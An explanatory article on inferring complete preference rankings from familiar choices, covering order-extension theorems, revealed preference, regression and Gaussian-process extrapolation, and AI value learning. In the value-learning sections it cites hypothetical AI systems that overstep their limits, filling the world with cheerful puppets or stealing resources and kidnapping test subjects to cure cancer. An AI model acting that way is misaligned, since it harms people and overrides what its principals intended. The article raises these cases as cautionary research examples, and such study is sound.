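# Extrapolating human preferences from familiar situations to arbitrary outcomes

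## Ordinary choices and a complete ranking of outcomes

Nearly everything people rank in daily life is familiar, such as meals, jobs, routes to work and election candidates. An economist, a friend or a computer program can use these choices to infer what a person wants. Extrapolating someone's preferences means using what was inferred to rank outcomes the person has never faced, including some that nobody has faced, such as the effects of a technology that does not exist yet. The subject comes from decision theory, the study of how beliefs and desires bear on choice. Researchers in artificial intelligence took it up because a system that acts on people's behalf may bring about situations for which nobody has supplied an example.

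### The terms, over breakfast

Suppose that Mara, at the café where she has breakfast, chooses coffee over tea and tea over orange juice. An *outcome* is a way things could turn out, described in as much detail as the choice requires. On most mornings, "coffee" is enough detail. But if the machine is slow, "coffee now" and "coffee in half an hour" are different outcomes, and she may well prefer the first to tea and tea to the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* gives a similar example, in which somebody's preference between a batch of wood and a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture.

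A *preference ordering* is a ranking of outcomes from better to worse. Mara ranks coffee first, then tea, then orange juice. *2534 Lecture 2*, a set of University of Toronto lecture notes on utility theory, uses a similar breakfast example to explain why a ranking is more useful than a goal. The goal "coffee" doesn't help someone choose if the café has run out or coffee means a thirty-minute wait, whereas a ranking includes the next best option.

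Decision theorists usually require an ordering to be transitive and complete. Transitivity means that if tea is at least as good as juice and coffee is at least as good as tea, then coffee is at least as good as juice. Completeness means that the ordering compares every pair of outcomes. This is trivial for three drinks but demanding for all states of affairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives a case where completeness looks doubtful, a comparison between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires anyone to have a view on how these compare. Most decision theorists do require that a person could fill in the missing comparisons without contradicting the ones already made. This is a weak demand, because it requires only that some completion exist and doesn't specify which one is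 right.

A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes so that a preferred outcome gets the higher number. Mara's could assign 3 to coffee, 2 to tea and 1 to juice. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the ordering is complete and transitive.

The *familiar range* is the set of outcomes about which people have made choices or settled judgements, and a *novel outcome* is one outside it. A *fitted model* is a utility function or rule chosen because it reproduces the observed choices. Suppose the café's coffee holds 90 milligrams of caffeine, its tea 45 and its juice none. The rule "the more caffeine the better" is then a fitted model of Mara, because it reproduces all her breakfast choices. *Extrapolation* is the use of a fitted model to rank novel outcomes. If a company brings out a drink with 2,000 milligrams of caffeine, the rule puts it far above coffee. Anyone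 who knows what caffeine does to the heart will doubt that Mara agrees, but that knowledge comes from outside her breakfast choices, which are no evidence either way.

### The value generalization problem

In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) calls this difficulty the value generalization problem. He represents a person's values as a function $V$, which gives each outcome $o$ the person cares about a number for how they would judge it if they encountered it. $V$ therefore covers outcomes the person has never thought about. He assumes that such a judgement exists, which is open to dispute. An AI system forms an estimate of $V$, called $V'$, by watching and listening to the person, but the person can communicate values only about a subset $S$ of the outcomes.

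Now grant the system complete success with everything the person communicates:

$$V'(o) = V(o) \quad \text{for every } o \text{ in } S.$$

Nothing follows about outcomes outside $S$. The system could be right about everything it had a chance to learn and still rank those outcomes in any order.

De Font-Reaulx's own example of such an outcome is a scorpion in his bedroom. He would much rather not have one there, but he has never had the chance to show it, for instance by running away from one. So $S$ is smaller than one might have thought, since it leaves out even ordinary dislikes. Some preferences outside $S$ are still easy to guess. De Font-Reaulx is highly confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he barely knows of, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight either. He goes on to argue that many such guesses are reliable because people value some things for the sake of other things.

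How hard it is to infer a complete ranking of outcomes from ordinary choices depends on what human values are like. If people valued things exactly in proportion to the pleasure and pain in them, a small sample of choices would be enough to find a rule that covers every outcome. Writers on AI safety mostly assume instead that values are irreducibly complex. De Font-Reaulx illustrates their view with a list that includes burgers, freedom of speech, the survival of the tiger, a goal for Liverpool and a proof of Fermat's last theorem, which have nothing obvious in common. He thinks the view is false. Even if he is right, the observed choices don't include the structure that ties these items together, so somebody has to supply it.

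Statistics can sometimes substitute for structure in predicting preferences. Spotify predicts fairly well whether a listener will like a band she has never heard because it has records of what she and many other people play. De Font-Reaulx gives two reasons why this approach won't work for all outcomes. First, much of what people care about depends on their own circumstances, and the habits of the population are a poor guide to those preferences. Second, there are no records to correlate for an outcome that has never happened before.

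The problem also grows with the power of the system. A program that picks the next song can affect only a small set of outcomes, and it needs to be right only about people's preferences among those. A system with abilities beyond any human's could bring about far more outcomes, including unprecedented catastrophes, and it would need an accurate view of people's preferences among all of them. Statistical methods have the least data about the unprecedented outcomes.

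### Three gaps between choices and a ranking

It is easy to run the value generalization problem together with two other ways in which choices fall short of a ranking.

One problem is the gap between an act and the desire behind it. De Font-Reaulx imagines Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label, and the act is the same either way. An observer who knows that Ben hates anchovies has good reason to think he made a mistake. But an observer who knows neither what a person wants nor what mistakes the person makes cannot work out both from behaviour without further assumptions. De Font-Reaulx reserves the word "underdetermination" for this gap, although the term fits any case in which the data agree with several rankings. Still, the gap concerns outcomes about which there is evidence, such as Ben's choice at the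 shelf.

If a utility function only has to represent the order of outcomes, its numbers can be changed in any way that preserves that order. Mara's 3, 2 and 1 could as well be 100, 7 and 2. Comparing gambles, however, requires numbers that also record how far apart the outcomes are. Suppose one lottery gives an even chance of a prize worth 2 or a prize worth 4, and another gives an even chance of 0 or 5. Their averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first looks better. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four prizes in the same order but raises the second lottery's average to 5, so the second now looks better.

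The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how to get them with three holidays. A traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and she finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam counts as 0 and Cardiff as 1, Bangkok must be 3/4. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must be 4. The second scale is four times the first plus one, and in general two such functions $u$ and $u'$ represent the same preferences when

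$$u' = a\,u + b, \qquad a > 0.$$

Choosing the zero point and unit of a utility function is like choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The choice doesn't change any comparison between outcomes or gambles, familiar or novel, so nobody has to settle it before acting.

The remaining gap is one of coverage, and it is the gap that makes extrapolation hard: the data concern only some of the outcomes. Go back to Mara and write $c$ for the milligrams of caffeine in a drink. Compare two utility functions:

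$$u_1(c) = c, \qquad u_2(c) = \begin{cases} c & \text{if } c \le 200 \\ 400 - c & \text{if } c > 200. \end{cases}$$

The two functions assign the same number to each item on the café's menu. But $u_1$ assigns the new drink 2,000, ranking it first, while $u_2$ assigns it −1,600, ranking it below orange juice. No change of scale turns one function into the other, because they rank the outcomes differently. Even an observer who knew for certain that Mara wanted each drink she ordered, and who fixed a scale by convention, could watch her order from the menu a thousand more times without getting any closer to choosing between $u_1$ and $u_2$. Choosing would require evidence from beyond the menu or an assumption about what her preferences are like.

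*The Value Learning Problem* (Nate Soares, 2015) gave an early description of this difficulty in machines that learn from labelled examples. It began with an old parable about a program trained to spot tanks among trees. Its makers photographed empty woods on one day and woods with hidden tanks on the next. The program did extremely well, even on photographs held back from training, but then failed on new ones. The first day had been sunny and the second cloudy, and the program had learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. The held-back photographs could not reveal the error because they came from the same two days.

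Soares then asked what would happen if the examples were outcomes instead of photographs. Suppose people give high ratings to real cases of human happiness and low ratings to real cases of pointless suffering. These ratings fit a simple rule that human-shaped things are very valuable when they say they are happy, and a system that followed this rule might fill the world with cheerful animatronic puppets. The makers would have left puppets out of the examples because it seemed too obvious that puppets don't count. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) offers more recent evidence of the same weakness. It paired a deep value with a superficial preference in every example, and the models it tested tended to carry the superficial preference over to new cases.

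As a remedy, Soares hoped for a system that would notice what its examples left unspecified and ask the programmers about it. But he saw that examples leave countless details open, most of them unimportant. The system might ask about wind patterns and elevation first, and the programmers might lose interest before it asked whether the happy figures need brains.

### Who needs the whole ranking

Like everyone, Mara gets through life without a complete ranking of outcomes. Someone choosing among five objects who knows which one she likes best doesn't need to rank the other four. People want a complete ranking because of a particular ambition they have for machines.

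Shah (2018), in *What is ambitious value learning?*, defines ambitious value learning as the attempt to infer, from human behaviour, an explicit utility function that captures what humans care about, which an AI system then maximises. Shah's follow-up, *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, says the function has to be "safe to maximize". The aim is to do better than people could do for themselves, since a system that only copied them would not need the function. Such a system will consider plans no human has thought of, and it must compare all the plans available to it to find the best one, so a single novel outcome with a mistakenly high utility is enough to mislead it.

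Shah discusses the idea assuming unlimited computing power and unlimited data. Under this assumption, researchers could place a person in any simulated environment, with false memories of the life that led there, and see what the person does. In de Font-Reaulx's terms, the assumption lets $S$ grow until it includes everything. A reader replied that even this would not work, because someone with different experiences is a different person with different values. Shah answered that anyone who believes this has good reason to give up on finding the true human utility function by any method. More realistic schemes face a similar problem, because learning what a person thinks of a strange outcome requires acquainting them with it, which may change what they think.

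*What is narrow value learning?*, by Shah, describes the other end of the scale, where a system should behave as people want in some limited domain and isn't expected to cope with novel circumstances. The domain can be small, such as learning what food somebody likes, or very large, such as learning their life goals and helping them succeed. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes a similar distinction in Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. His narrow system learns that its user wants an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or wants to fix a bug without causing new ones. It can keep asking questions as circumstances change, so it doesn't need to work out in advance what the user would think of radically unfamiliar cases.

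People disagree about whether that is enough, and Christiano gives arguments for both sides. He grants that a sufficiently clever machine will make much better long-term plans than humans do, and that people will eventually want to use those plans. But he points out that some of people's narrower aims are very useful, such as staying in control of their AI systems or better understanding what they want. A machine that served those aims well could leave the remote questions to its users. He expects narrow methods to simplify the problem a good deal even for very capable systems, though he says the relationship is not well understood.

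Soares is less hopeful about small tasks. He gives the example of a seemingly limited order to cure cancer without harming the patient. The order doesn't rule out stealing the necessary resources, kidnapping people as test subjects or covering the countryside with robotic laboratories. He concludes that a superintelligent system would need detailed knowledge of what people value to carry out even simple tasks safely. If it had a concrete goal, the only thing it wouldn't need to do is work out what its operators would want if they knew more and had longer to think.

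The two views are closer than they look, because they concern systems with different powers. How much of the ranking a system needs depends on the range of outcomes its plans can reach, which is hard to judge from the wording of the task. A program that fixes a bug by editing one file and running the tests will produce few results that are new to its users. If a system with the same instruction can also buy computers, hire contractors and rewrite other people's software, it will have to choose among many results its users have never considered.

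## How many rankings agree with the same choices

The two utility functions for Mara's drinks agreed on the whole café menu but disagreed about a drink with 2,000 milligrams of caffeine. With bare rankings, this kind of disagreement is possible whenever the choices don't already connect two outcomes. One complete ranking fits every choice and puts the first outcome higher, and another fits equally well and puts the second higher.

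### Why an open pair can go either way

The notation $a \succ b$ means that a person ranks outcome $a$ above outcome $b$. A *partial order* is a set of such comparisons that is transitive and never ranks an outcome above itself. It may leave some pairs unranked. Mara's choices, together with the comparisons that follow from them by transitivity, form a partial order. A *complete extension* keeps all the comparisons in a partial order and adds one for every remaining pair.

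Szpilrajn (1930), in *Sur l'extension de l'ordre partiel*, proved that every partial order has a complete extension, and that for any unranked pair one can choose which outcome comes first. *Generalizations of Szpilrajn's Theorem in economic and game theories* (Andrikopoulos, 2017) sets out a two-step proof. The first step takes two outcomes $x$ and $y$ that the choices don't connect and adds the ranking $x \succ y$. By transitivity, everything at least as good as $x$ must then rank above everything at most as good as $y$, and only these comparisons are added.

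Could one of the additions contradict a comparison that was already there? Suppose it did. Then there is some $a$ at least as good as $x$ and some $b$ no better than $y$, and the choices already put $b$ above $a$. That gives

$$y \succeq b \succ a \succeq x,$$

so the choices ranked $y$ above $x$ all along, and the pair was not open after all. The decree is therefore safe, and the opposite decree is safe for the same reason. The second step is to repeat this until no open pair remains. If there are infinitely many outcomes the repetition never ends, and Szpilrajn's proof relies on a principle of set theory, Zorn's lemma, which guarantees that a complete ranking exists without constructing one.

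Dushnik and Miller (1941) concluded in *Partially Ordered Sets* that the comparisons on which all complete extensions of a partial order agree are exactly those in the original order. So if a comparison follows neither from the choices nor from transitivity, the choices do not determine it.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a version that bears even more directly on novel outcomes. As Andrikopoulos states it, if the data leave a set of outcomes unconnected with each other, one can rank those outcomes in any order and still find a complete ranking that respects both the data and that order. Somebody who dislikes a fitted model's ranking of ten future technologies can reverse it, and Mara's breakfast choices will be no evidence against the new order. *Order Extension and Szpilrajn's Theorem* (Zeller and Stevens, 2025) gives a computer-checked proof of a version of the result that allows ties.

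### Counting the rankings

Suppose a person has fully ranked four familiar outcomes and has no view on two novel ones, $x$ and $y$. Place $x$ first. It can go above all four, below all four or into one of the three gaps between them, which makes five positions. There are now five outcomes in a row, so $y$ has six positions. The total is

$$5 \times 6 = \frac{6!}{4!} = 30.$$

Outcome $x$ ranks above $y$ in 15 of the 30 rankings, since swapping the two names turns each such ranking into one where $y$ ranks above $x$. Outcome $x$ ranks above the best familiar outcome in 6 of the 30, because $x$ then has only one possible position relative to the familiar outcomes and $y$ still has six. If ties are allowed, there are 91 rankings instead of 30.

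With ten familiar outcomes and ten novel ones, $20!/10!$ rankings without ties, or about 670 billion, agree with the same choices among the familiar outcomes. The ten novel outcomes have about 3.6 million possible orders, and each can interleave with the familiar ten in 184,756 ways.

In one fifth of these rankings, $x$ beats the best familiar outcome, but that does not mean it has a one in five chance of doing so, because the fraction depends on how finely somebody chose to describe the menu. If one of the four familiar outcomes is split into two, such as a large coffee and a small one, the fraction falls to one in six, though nobody has learned anything about $x$. Treating all 30 rankings as equally likely is also an assumption about the person's preferences, and usually a poor one. Anyone who knows what $x$ is, or who favours simple rules, will find some of the rankings much more plausible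 than others.

The count is a better guide to how much information is missing. A choice between two outcomes can't be guaranteed to eliminate more than half of the remaining rankings, so finding the person's ranking among 670 billion may take at least 40 answers. A person who was able to answer the questions could do so in an afternoon. The problem is hard because none of the 40 answers can come from choices among the ten familiar outcomes.

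Two complete rankings are enough to show which comparisons the familiar choices leave open. Dushnik and Miller defined the *dimension* of a partial order as the smallest number of complete rankings whose shared comparisons are exactly that order, and here the dimension is two. One ranking puts all the novel outcomes above the familiar ones. The other puts them all below and reverses the order of the novel outcomes among themselves. The two rankings agree about every pair of familiar outcomes and disagree about every other pair.

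### Adding structure

So far, outcomes have been bare labels, and real outcomes have properties that can support further assumptions.

*Monotonicity* is the assumption that more of a good thing is better. In the example with 30 rankings, if $x$ contains more of every good than the best familiar outcome, only 6 rankings are consistent with monotonicity. If $y$ also contains more of every good than $x$, only one is. But monotonicity doesn't help with a novel outcome that has more of one good and less of another. If the amounts are independent random draws, one of two bundles contains more of everything half the time when there are two goods, and once in 512 times when there are ten.

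The monotonicity assumption can also be false. Monotonicity in caffeine would rule out the utility function that turns downward at 200 milligrams, which anyone worried about Mara's heart would want to keep. Some outcomes also have no agreed direction of improvement. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Preference Identification*, mention the literature on school places, where the assumption would require every family to rank the schools alike.

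*Continuity* is the assumption that sufficiently small changes in two outcomes don't reverse a strict preference between them. With finite data, it rules out very little about untested cases. A continuous curve can pass through any finite set of points, so assuming continuity eliminates none of the 30 rankings.

Chambers and colleagues give an example in which the outcomes are the numbers from 0 to 1 and the subject always prefers the larger number. Suppose the experiment compares many pairs, none containing a number smaller than 0.01. A utility function that starts at 2 for the number zero, falls to 0 at 0.01 and then rises steadily to 1 is continuous and reproduces every choice, yet it ranks zero above one. Testing 0.001 as well would rule out this function, but not a similar one with a steeper fall. Only an infinite set of comparisons, with numbers arbitrarily close to both ends, would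 rule out all such functions by continuity.

*Expected utility* is a much stronger assumption. It requires people to rank lotteries by their average utility, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Suppose the lottery method from the holiday example puts Mara's orange juice at 0, her tea at 0.6 and her coffee at 1. These three numbers determine how she ranks the infinitely many possible lotteries over the three drinks.

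Let the new drink have utility $t$. No lottery over coffee, tea and juice contains $t$, so her choices among those lotteries place no limit on it. The assumption does yield a few conclusions about the new drink all the same. Mara must prefer an even chance of coffee or the new drink to an even chance of tea or the new drink, because

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}t > \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6) + \tfrac{1}{2}t$$

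whatever $t$ may be. A bare ranking would leave that comparison open. But whether she prefers the new drink to coffee still depends entirely on $t$.

One point of indifference is enough to fix it. If she finds the new drink exactly as good as a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of coffee and a 30 per cent chance of juice, $t$ is 0.7. If the drink is worse than juice, she needs a different lottery, one that gives the new drink with probability $q$ and coffee otherwise. When she finds this lottery exactly as good as juice for certain,

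$$q\,t + (1 - q) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = -\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

If she reaches that point when the chance of the new drink is only 1 per cent, $t$ is −99. Ten novel outcomes require ten such numbers, and each number can take any value until someone compares its outcome with familiar ones.

### What purchases reveal

For decades, economists have faced a practical version of this problem when they try to predict what a household will buy at some prices from what it bought at others. These data are more informative than a list of pairwise choices, because the household chose each purchase over everything else it could have afforded.

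Let $p^t$ be the prices in week $t$ and $q^t$ the quantities Mara buys. If

$$p^t \cdot q^s \le p^t \cdot q^t,$$

she could have bought the week-$s$ bundle in week $t$, and her purchase reveals that she likes $q^t$ at least as well. If the bundle would have cost strictly less, she could have had it with something extra, so she must like $q^t$ better. Her purchases fit no increasing utility function if these comparisons run in a circle that includes a strict one. Afriat's theorem, which Sydney Afriat published in 1967, is that such circles are the only obstacle. As Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, put it, purchases are consistent with maximising a continuous and increasing utility function if and only if they contain no such cycle.

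Take two weeks. In week A, coffees and rolls cost \$1 each, and Mara spends \$10 on five of each. In week B a coffee costs \$3 and a roll still \$1, and she spends \$18 on three coffees and nine rolls. Neither bundle was affordable in the other week, so there is no circle. Treat both goods as divisible, and write $n$ for coffees and $r$ for rolls. One utility function that fits is

$$u(n, r) = \min\{\,n + r - 10,\;\; 3n + r - 18\,\}.$$

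Each expression inside the brackets is the bundle's cost at one week's prices minus what Mara spent that week. No bundle she could afford in either week scores above zero, and both her purchases score exactly zero. Multiplying either expression by any positive number gives another function that fits her choices.

Suppose coffee now costs \$2, a roll costs \$1, and she has \$15 to spend. The function above predicts that she buys four coffees. Multiplying its first expression by 3 changes the prediction to 4.5, and multiplying the second by 3 instead changes it to 3.5. Her earlier purchases can't determine which prediction is right, but they do rule out some answers. She can still afford the bundle from week A, so whatever she buys must be at least as good as that. Buying six coffees and three rolls would contradict her choice in week A, because that bundle cost only \$9 then and she spent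 \$10 on something else. In the same way, two coffees and eleven rolls would have cost \$17 in week B, when she spent \$18. Checking all the possibilities leaves between three and five coffees.

Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, developed this kind of forecast, which makes no assumption about the formula for the utility function. It yields a range of purchases, and the range widens as the new budget moves away from the old ones:

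| New budget, with rolls at \$1 | Coffees Mara could afford | Coffees consistent with weeks A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee at \$2, \$15 to spend | 0 to 7.5 | 3 to 5 |
| Coffee at \$10, \$60 to spend | 0 to 6 | 0 to just under 5.6 |
| Coffee at \$1, \$100 to spend | 0 to 100 | 0 to 100 |

In the first row, the relative price of coffee lies between the two that Mara has faced, and both old bundles cost exactly \$15. In the second, the relative price is far outside the range in the data, and her old purchases rule out only a tiny fraction of what she could buy. In the last row, prices are the same as in week A and her budget is ten times larger, but every way of spending it all is consistent with the data. She could not have afforded any such bundle in either earlier week, so we can't infer anything from her not buying it then.

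The bundles households bought in the past rarely cost exactly the new budget. Blundell, Browning and Crawford (2008), in *Best Nonparametric Bounds on Demand Responses*, addressed this by estimating how purchases change with income at each observed set of prices and combining those estimates with the revealed comparisons. This makes better use of the price changes households have experienced, but it can't produce a price for something that was never on sale.

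Afriat's result also implies that whenever some increasing utility function fits a finite record of purchases from ordinary budgets, a concave one fits too. A concave function has no increasing returns along any line from one bundle to another. The function with the two expressions above is concave. So no finite record of Mara's purchases from ordinary budgets could prove that her true utility function isn't concave.

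### When fitted preferences converge on the true ones

*Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017), which grew out of *Preference Identification*, gives conditions under which observing more choices leads to a person's true preference. An experimenter, Alice, offers a subject, Bob, one pair of alternatives after another. After each choice, she picks any preference that fits all his choices so far. If the conditions hold, her picks converge on Bob's true preference, however she chooses among those that fit. For any two alternatives that Bob strictly ranks, she ranks them correctly from some point on.

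Apart from a technical requirement on the space of alternatives, which ordinary quantities and lotteries meet, Alice needs two restrictions on the preferences she considers and one on her experiment. The preferences must be *locally strict*, meaning that whenever $x$ is at least as good as $y$, there are alternatives as close as one likes to $x$ and $y$ where the one near $x$ is strictly better than the one near $y$. This rules out the preference that is indifferent between everything, which fits all possible data because Bob has to pick one alternative from each pair even if he doesn't care which he gets, so his choices can never exclude a tie.

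The set of candidates must also be *closed*, meaning that a sequence of preferences in the set can't converge on one outside it. This rules out cases like the utility functions that plunge near zero. Each is locally strict, and Alice can keep choosing steeper ones as her tests get closer to zero. But they converge on a preference in which zero ties with every other number, which is neither Bob's preference nor locally strict. Chambers and colleagues prove that if Alice admits every locally strict candidate, then whatever Bob's preference, she can fit all his choices at every stage and still approach total indifference.

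Alice can avoid this problem by assuming a restriction such as monotonicity, together with a weak form of transitivity. Every function with a plunge violates monotonicity, so she never considers them. Assuming expected utility works too. The theorem therefore depends on assumptions about preferences, since Alice has to exclude the troublesome candidates before the first choice. If Bob really does love zero, she would be wrong to exclude them.

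Bob may make errors, as long as he picks the better alternative more than half the time whenever he strictly prefers one. Alice looks for the preference that disagrees with the fewest of his choices. If she draws her pairs at random from the whole range of alternatives and ties almost never arise, this estimate also converges to Bob's true preference. For lotteries, however, the number of choices that guarantees a given accuracy rises steeply with the number of prizes.

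A utility function is harder to recover than a preference. Suppose Alice has Bob's ranking exactly right at every stage, but represents it at stage $n$ by his true utility function divided by $n$. Each function gives the correct ranking, but the functions shrink towards zero everywhere, and a utility function that is zero everywhere represents total indifference. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), in *Recovering Utility*, point out that decision theorists often treat the uniqueness of a utility representation as proof that choices can reveal it, but that uniqueness is not enough with finite data. They obtain positive results for uncertain monetary payoffs, where everyone can agree that a larger payment in every circumstance is better.

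For novel outcomes, the requirement on Alice's experiment matters most. The alternatives she tests must be *dense*, meaning that every region of the space, however small, eventually contains one, and she must eventually compare every pair of alternatives she uses. If she never tests a region, then for general classes of preferences, even complete knowledge of preferences elsewhere isn't enough to infer preferences inside it. If Mara tried a different drink every morning, with caffeine doses spaced ever more finely between 0 and 200 milligrams, Alice could learn Mara's preferences in that range as precisely as she liked, but the two utility functions that diverge above 200 milligrams would both still fit Mara's choices.

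Expected utility can relax the requirement because its formula is rigid. Chambers and colleagues note that choices within a small region of lotteries can determine a preference over all lotteries, as long as the region includes small variations in the probability of every prize. In principle, Alice could offer only lotteries in which the chance of the new drink never exceeds 2 per cent, work out $t$ from Mara's choices, and use it to rank getting the drink for certain. But the drink has to be among the prizes, and Mara has to have some opinion of it when she chooses.

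## How models that fit the same choices diverge on new cases

To be sure of recovering Bob's preferences, Alice had to test every region of the space of alternatives. Records of ordinary life cover only a narrow strip of that space, because the good features of an outcome tend to occur together. For instance, people in good health usually have more energy and get out more than people in poor health. Two models fitted to such records can therefore agree along the whole strip but disagree about nearly everything outside it.

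### Two features that always agree

Suppose an observer wants to learn how Mara judges people's lives. He describes each life by two numbers. Life satisfaction, $s$, is how highly the person rates their life as a whole, and positive emotion, $e$, is how much they laugh and enjoy themselves day to day. The two numbers are equal in every life Mara has come across. She has judged five such lives, from (1,1) to (5,5), and scored them 1 to 5 in that order.

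Now take three novel outcomes. $P = (10, 0)$ is a life that its owner rates extremely highly and never enjoys. $Q = (0, 10)$ is constant enjoyment in a life that its owner thinks worthless. $R = (6, 6)$ is slightly better on both counts than anything Mara has seen. Here are four rules that reproduce her five scores exactly:

| Rule | (1,1) to (5,5) | $P$ | $Q$ | $R$ | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
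| Life satisfaction, $s$ | 1 to 5 | 10 | 0 | 6 | $P$ |
| Positive emotion, $e$ | 1 to 5 | 0 | 10 | 6 | $Q$ |
| Mean, $(s+e)/2$ | 1 to 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | $R$ |
| Minimum, $\min(s,e)$ | 1 to 5 | 0 | 0 | 6 | $R$ |

As with the café menu, more judgements of familiar lives wouldn't help the observer choose between these four rules, and they aren't the only candidates. Take any rule $f$ that fits and any function $g$ at all, and the rule

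$$f(s,e) + (s - e)\,g(s,e)$$

fits too, because the added term is zero for every familiar life. Even among weighted averages of the form $ws + (1-w)e$, there is one that puts each of the three novel outcomes first. $P$ scores $10w$, $Q$ scores $10(1-w)$ and $R$ always scores 6, so $P$ comes first if $w$ is above 0.6, $Q$ if it is below 0.4, and $R$ in between. Setting $w = 2$ gives $2s - e$, which fits Mara's scores perfectly although it counts enjoyment against a life.

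Monotonicity would exclude that last rule and put $R$ above all the familiar lives, but it would not determine the order of $P$, $Q$ and $R$.

A single life off the diagonal, where the two features differ, would help a great deal. The four rules score $(4,2)$ at 4, 2, 3 and 2, so if Mara gives it a 3, only the mean fits her judgement. Such cases are rare in ordinary life, and when they do occur, the two features usually differ by so little that a small inconsistency in Mara's judgement hides the effect.

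### How uncertain a linear model becomes

Statisticians have an exact expression for this in linear regression, the standard method of fitting weights to data. Suppose Mara's score for a life $x = (s, e)$ is a weighted sum of its two features plus a random error with variance $\sigma^2$, independent from one life to the next. Stack the familiar lives as the rows of a matrix $X$ and her scores in a column $y$. The weights with the smallest total squared error are $\hat w = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$. The errors in $y$ carry over into these weights, and from the weights into the predicted score $x^\top \hat w$ for a new life, whose variance is

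$$\sigma^2\, x^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x.$$

The matrix $X^\top X$ measures how much evidence the familiar lives provide in each direction. Two directions matter here. In one, the features rise together, and in the other, one feature rises as the other falls. The eigenvalue of $X^\top X$ for a direction is the sum of the familiar lives' squared distances along it. For Mara's five lives, the eigenvalues are 110 and 0. A zero eigenvalue means that $X^\top X$ has no inverse and that the data place no limit on predictions in that direction.

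In real data the features sometimes differ, so suppose the eigenvalues are 100 and 1. If a life three units from the origin lies in the direction in which the features move together, its predicted score has variance $3^2/100 = 0.09$ times $\sigma^2$. If it lies in the direction of their difference, the variance is $3^2/1 = 9$ times $\sigma^2$, a hundred times larger.

So an outcome's distance from familiar ones is a poor guide to how well a model predicts it. $R$ is better than any life in the data, but its prediction has a variance of only $0.72\sigma^2$. $P$ and $Q$ each lie about seven units along both directions, so their predictions have a variance of $50.5\sigma^2$. If Mara's scores are typically off by half a point, the standard error of the prediction is about 0.4 points for $R$ and 3.6 for $P$.

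Collecting more of the same data reduces these figures slowly. Doubling the number of ordinary lives halves the variance. But one judgement about a life three units out along the difference raises the small eigenvalue from 1 to 10, which cuts the variance at that point from $9\sigma^2$ to $0.9\sigma^2$. To get the same reduction from ordinary lives, the observer would need ten times as many.

All of this assumes the true rule is a weighted sum. Suppose Mara judges lives by the lower of satisfaction and enjoyment, and that in the familiar cases satisfaction exceeds enjoyment about as often as the reverse. Linear regression will then give the two features nearly equal weights and predict about 5 for $P$, where her score would be 0. More data from familiar cases will shrink the variance around 5 without moving the prediction towards 0. The formula measures uncertainty about the weights, so it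 can't be used to detect that a weighted sum is the wrong kind of rule.

### When the prior supplies the ranking

A more flexible kind of model avoids choosing a formula in advance. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, set out how to learn utility functions this way. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Before there are any data, it gives the utility of each outcome a mean $m$, and a function called the kernel determines how strongly the utilities of any two outcomes are correlated. A typical kernel is

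$$k(x, x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where the lengthscale $\ell$ controls how quickly the correlation fades with distance. This kernel is *stationary*, meaning that it depends only on the difference between the two outcomes and not on where they are.

After the model has seen scores $y$ for the familiar outcomes $X$, its mean prediction at a new outcome $x^*$ is

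$$m + k(x^*, X)\,\bigl(k(X,X) + \sigma^2 I\bigr)^{-1}(y - m).$$

Far from the data, every entry of $k(x^*, X)$ is close to zero, so the second term vanishes and the prediction is $m$, the number the modeller chose at the start. *Stationarity without mean reversion in improper Gaussian processes* (Ambrogioni, 2023) shows that this happens with every stationary kernel whose correlations decay fast enough, which includes nearly all the kernels people use.

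Such models can predict very well within the familiar range. Benavoli and Azzimonti simulate a resident who compares pairs of home temperatures between 10 and 25 degrees. After 19 comparisons, none involving 18 degrees, the model's prediction of whether she prefers 20 to 18 is still uncertain. After 40, it gives a probability close to 1 that she does, although she never compared those two. But 18 degrees is in the middle of the range. With their lengthscale of 1.5 degrees, the correlation between the utilities of 25 and 35 degrees is about two in ten billion, so the same model would give about even odds that she prefers a home at 60 degrees to one at 35.

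With that lengthscale and Mara's five scores, a Gaussian process reproduces the scores exactly and gives $P$ and $Q$ the prior mean $m$. $R$ is close enough to (5,5) for the data to influence its predicted score, which is about $3.2 + 0.39m$. If $m$ is 0, $R$ ranks first with 3.2, though that is lower than the 5 Mara gave to a life that is worse in both respects. If $m$ is 10, $P$ and $Q$ tie for first with 10 and $R$ scores 7.1. The order changes when $m$ passes about 5.3, and Mara's judgements give no evidence about whether $m$ should be above or below that.

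Ambrogioni thinks the return to the mean is usually a mistake. He argues that if a girl has very high grades in primary school, it is safer to predict that she will do well at college than that she will be average. He instead builds kernels whose predictions stay near the value of the closest data point. Nearest-neighbour methods, which copy the score of the most similar known case, behave similarly and would give $P$, $Q$ and $R$ a 5 each. He points out that linear models and neural networks don't return to the mean either. So the ranking of the three lives depends on which kind of model the observer happens to pick.

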